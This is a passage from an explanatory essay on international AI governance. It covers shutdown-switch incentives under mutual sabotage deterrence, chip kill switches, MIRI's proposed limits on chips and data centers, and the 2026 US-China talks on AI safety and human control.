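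A shutdown switch could also be too easy to use. In the earlier model, stopping a dangerous project was worth 10 to the rival. If the switch works 95 percent of the time and using it lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.5, the rival does better by acting immediately than by doing nothing whenever it is more than about 5 percent sure that the project is dangerous. The rival would therefore shut down many harmless projects. If using the switch also stopped the rival's own project, lowering its payoff by another 4, the rival would have to be about 47 percent sure. A switch that stops both sides' work is therefore safer than one that lets each side stop only the other's.

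No rival governments are known to have built such a system, and neither country has shown much enthusiasm for its components. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its chips. The company replied that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, partly because hackers could exploit them. An off-switch on chips that run a power grid or an air defense network would be an obvious target in a war.

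**Limits on chips or their concentration.** MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars, take years to build and depend on equipment from very few suppliers, so they would be easier to monitor than training runs. The United States has restricted Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022, so governments have experience with such controls, but only in using them against a rival. MIRI acknowledges that its proposal would delay some of the benefits of AI.

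Limiting the number of chips at each site could undermine a limit on defenses, because developers would spread their projects over more sites, which makes sabotage harder. The agreement would also have to limit the total number of chips or the connections between sites. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could even dismantle data centers, as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A country would then need longer to break out of the agreement, but they note that a very capable AI could shorten that time, and that proving a country had deleted such an AI looks difficult.

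### What the United States and China have discussed

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

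Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He did not explain how either side would verify this.

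None of these accounts mentions defenses at data centers, maiming attacks or a limit on both countries' computing power. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which suggests that the American government is thinking about the problem differently. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers overseas. China may therefore have less to lose if somebody attacks those overseas data centers.

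The incident channel could still be useful for MAIM. An owner whose cooling system failed could ask whether the other country was responsible, although a denial would prove little. The two governments could also use the channel to announce any new tunnel or missile battery at a large data center before work began, and explain its purpose. This wouldn't require anyone to leave a site undefended. Satellites could reveal at least some unannounced construction.
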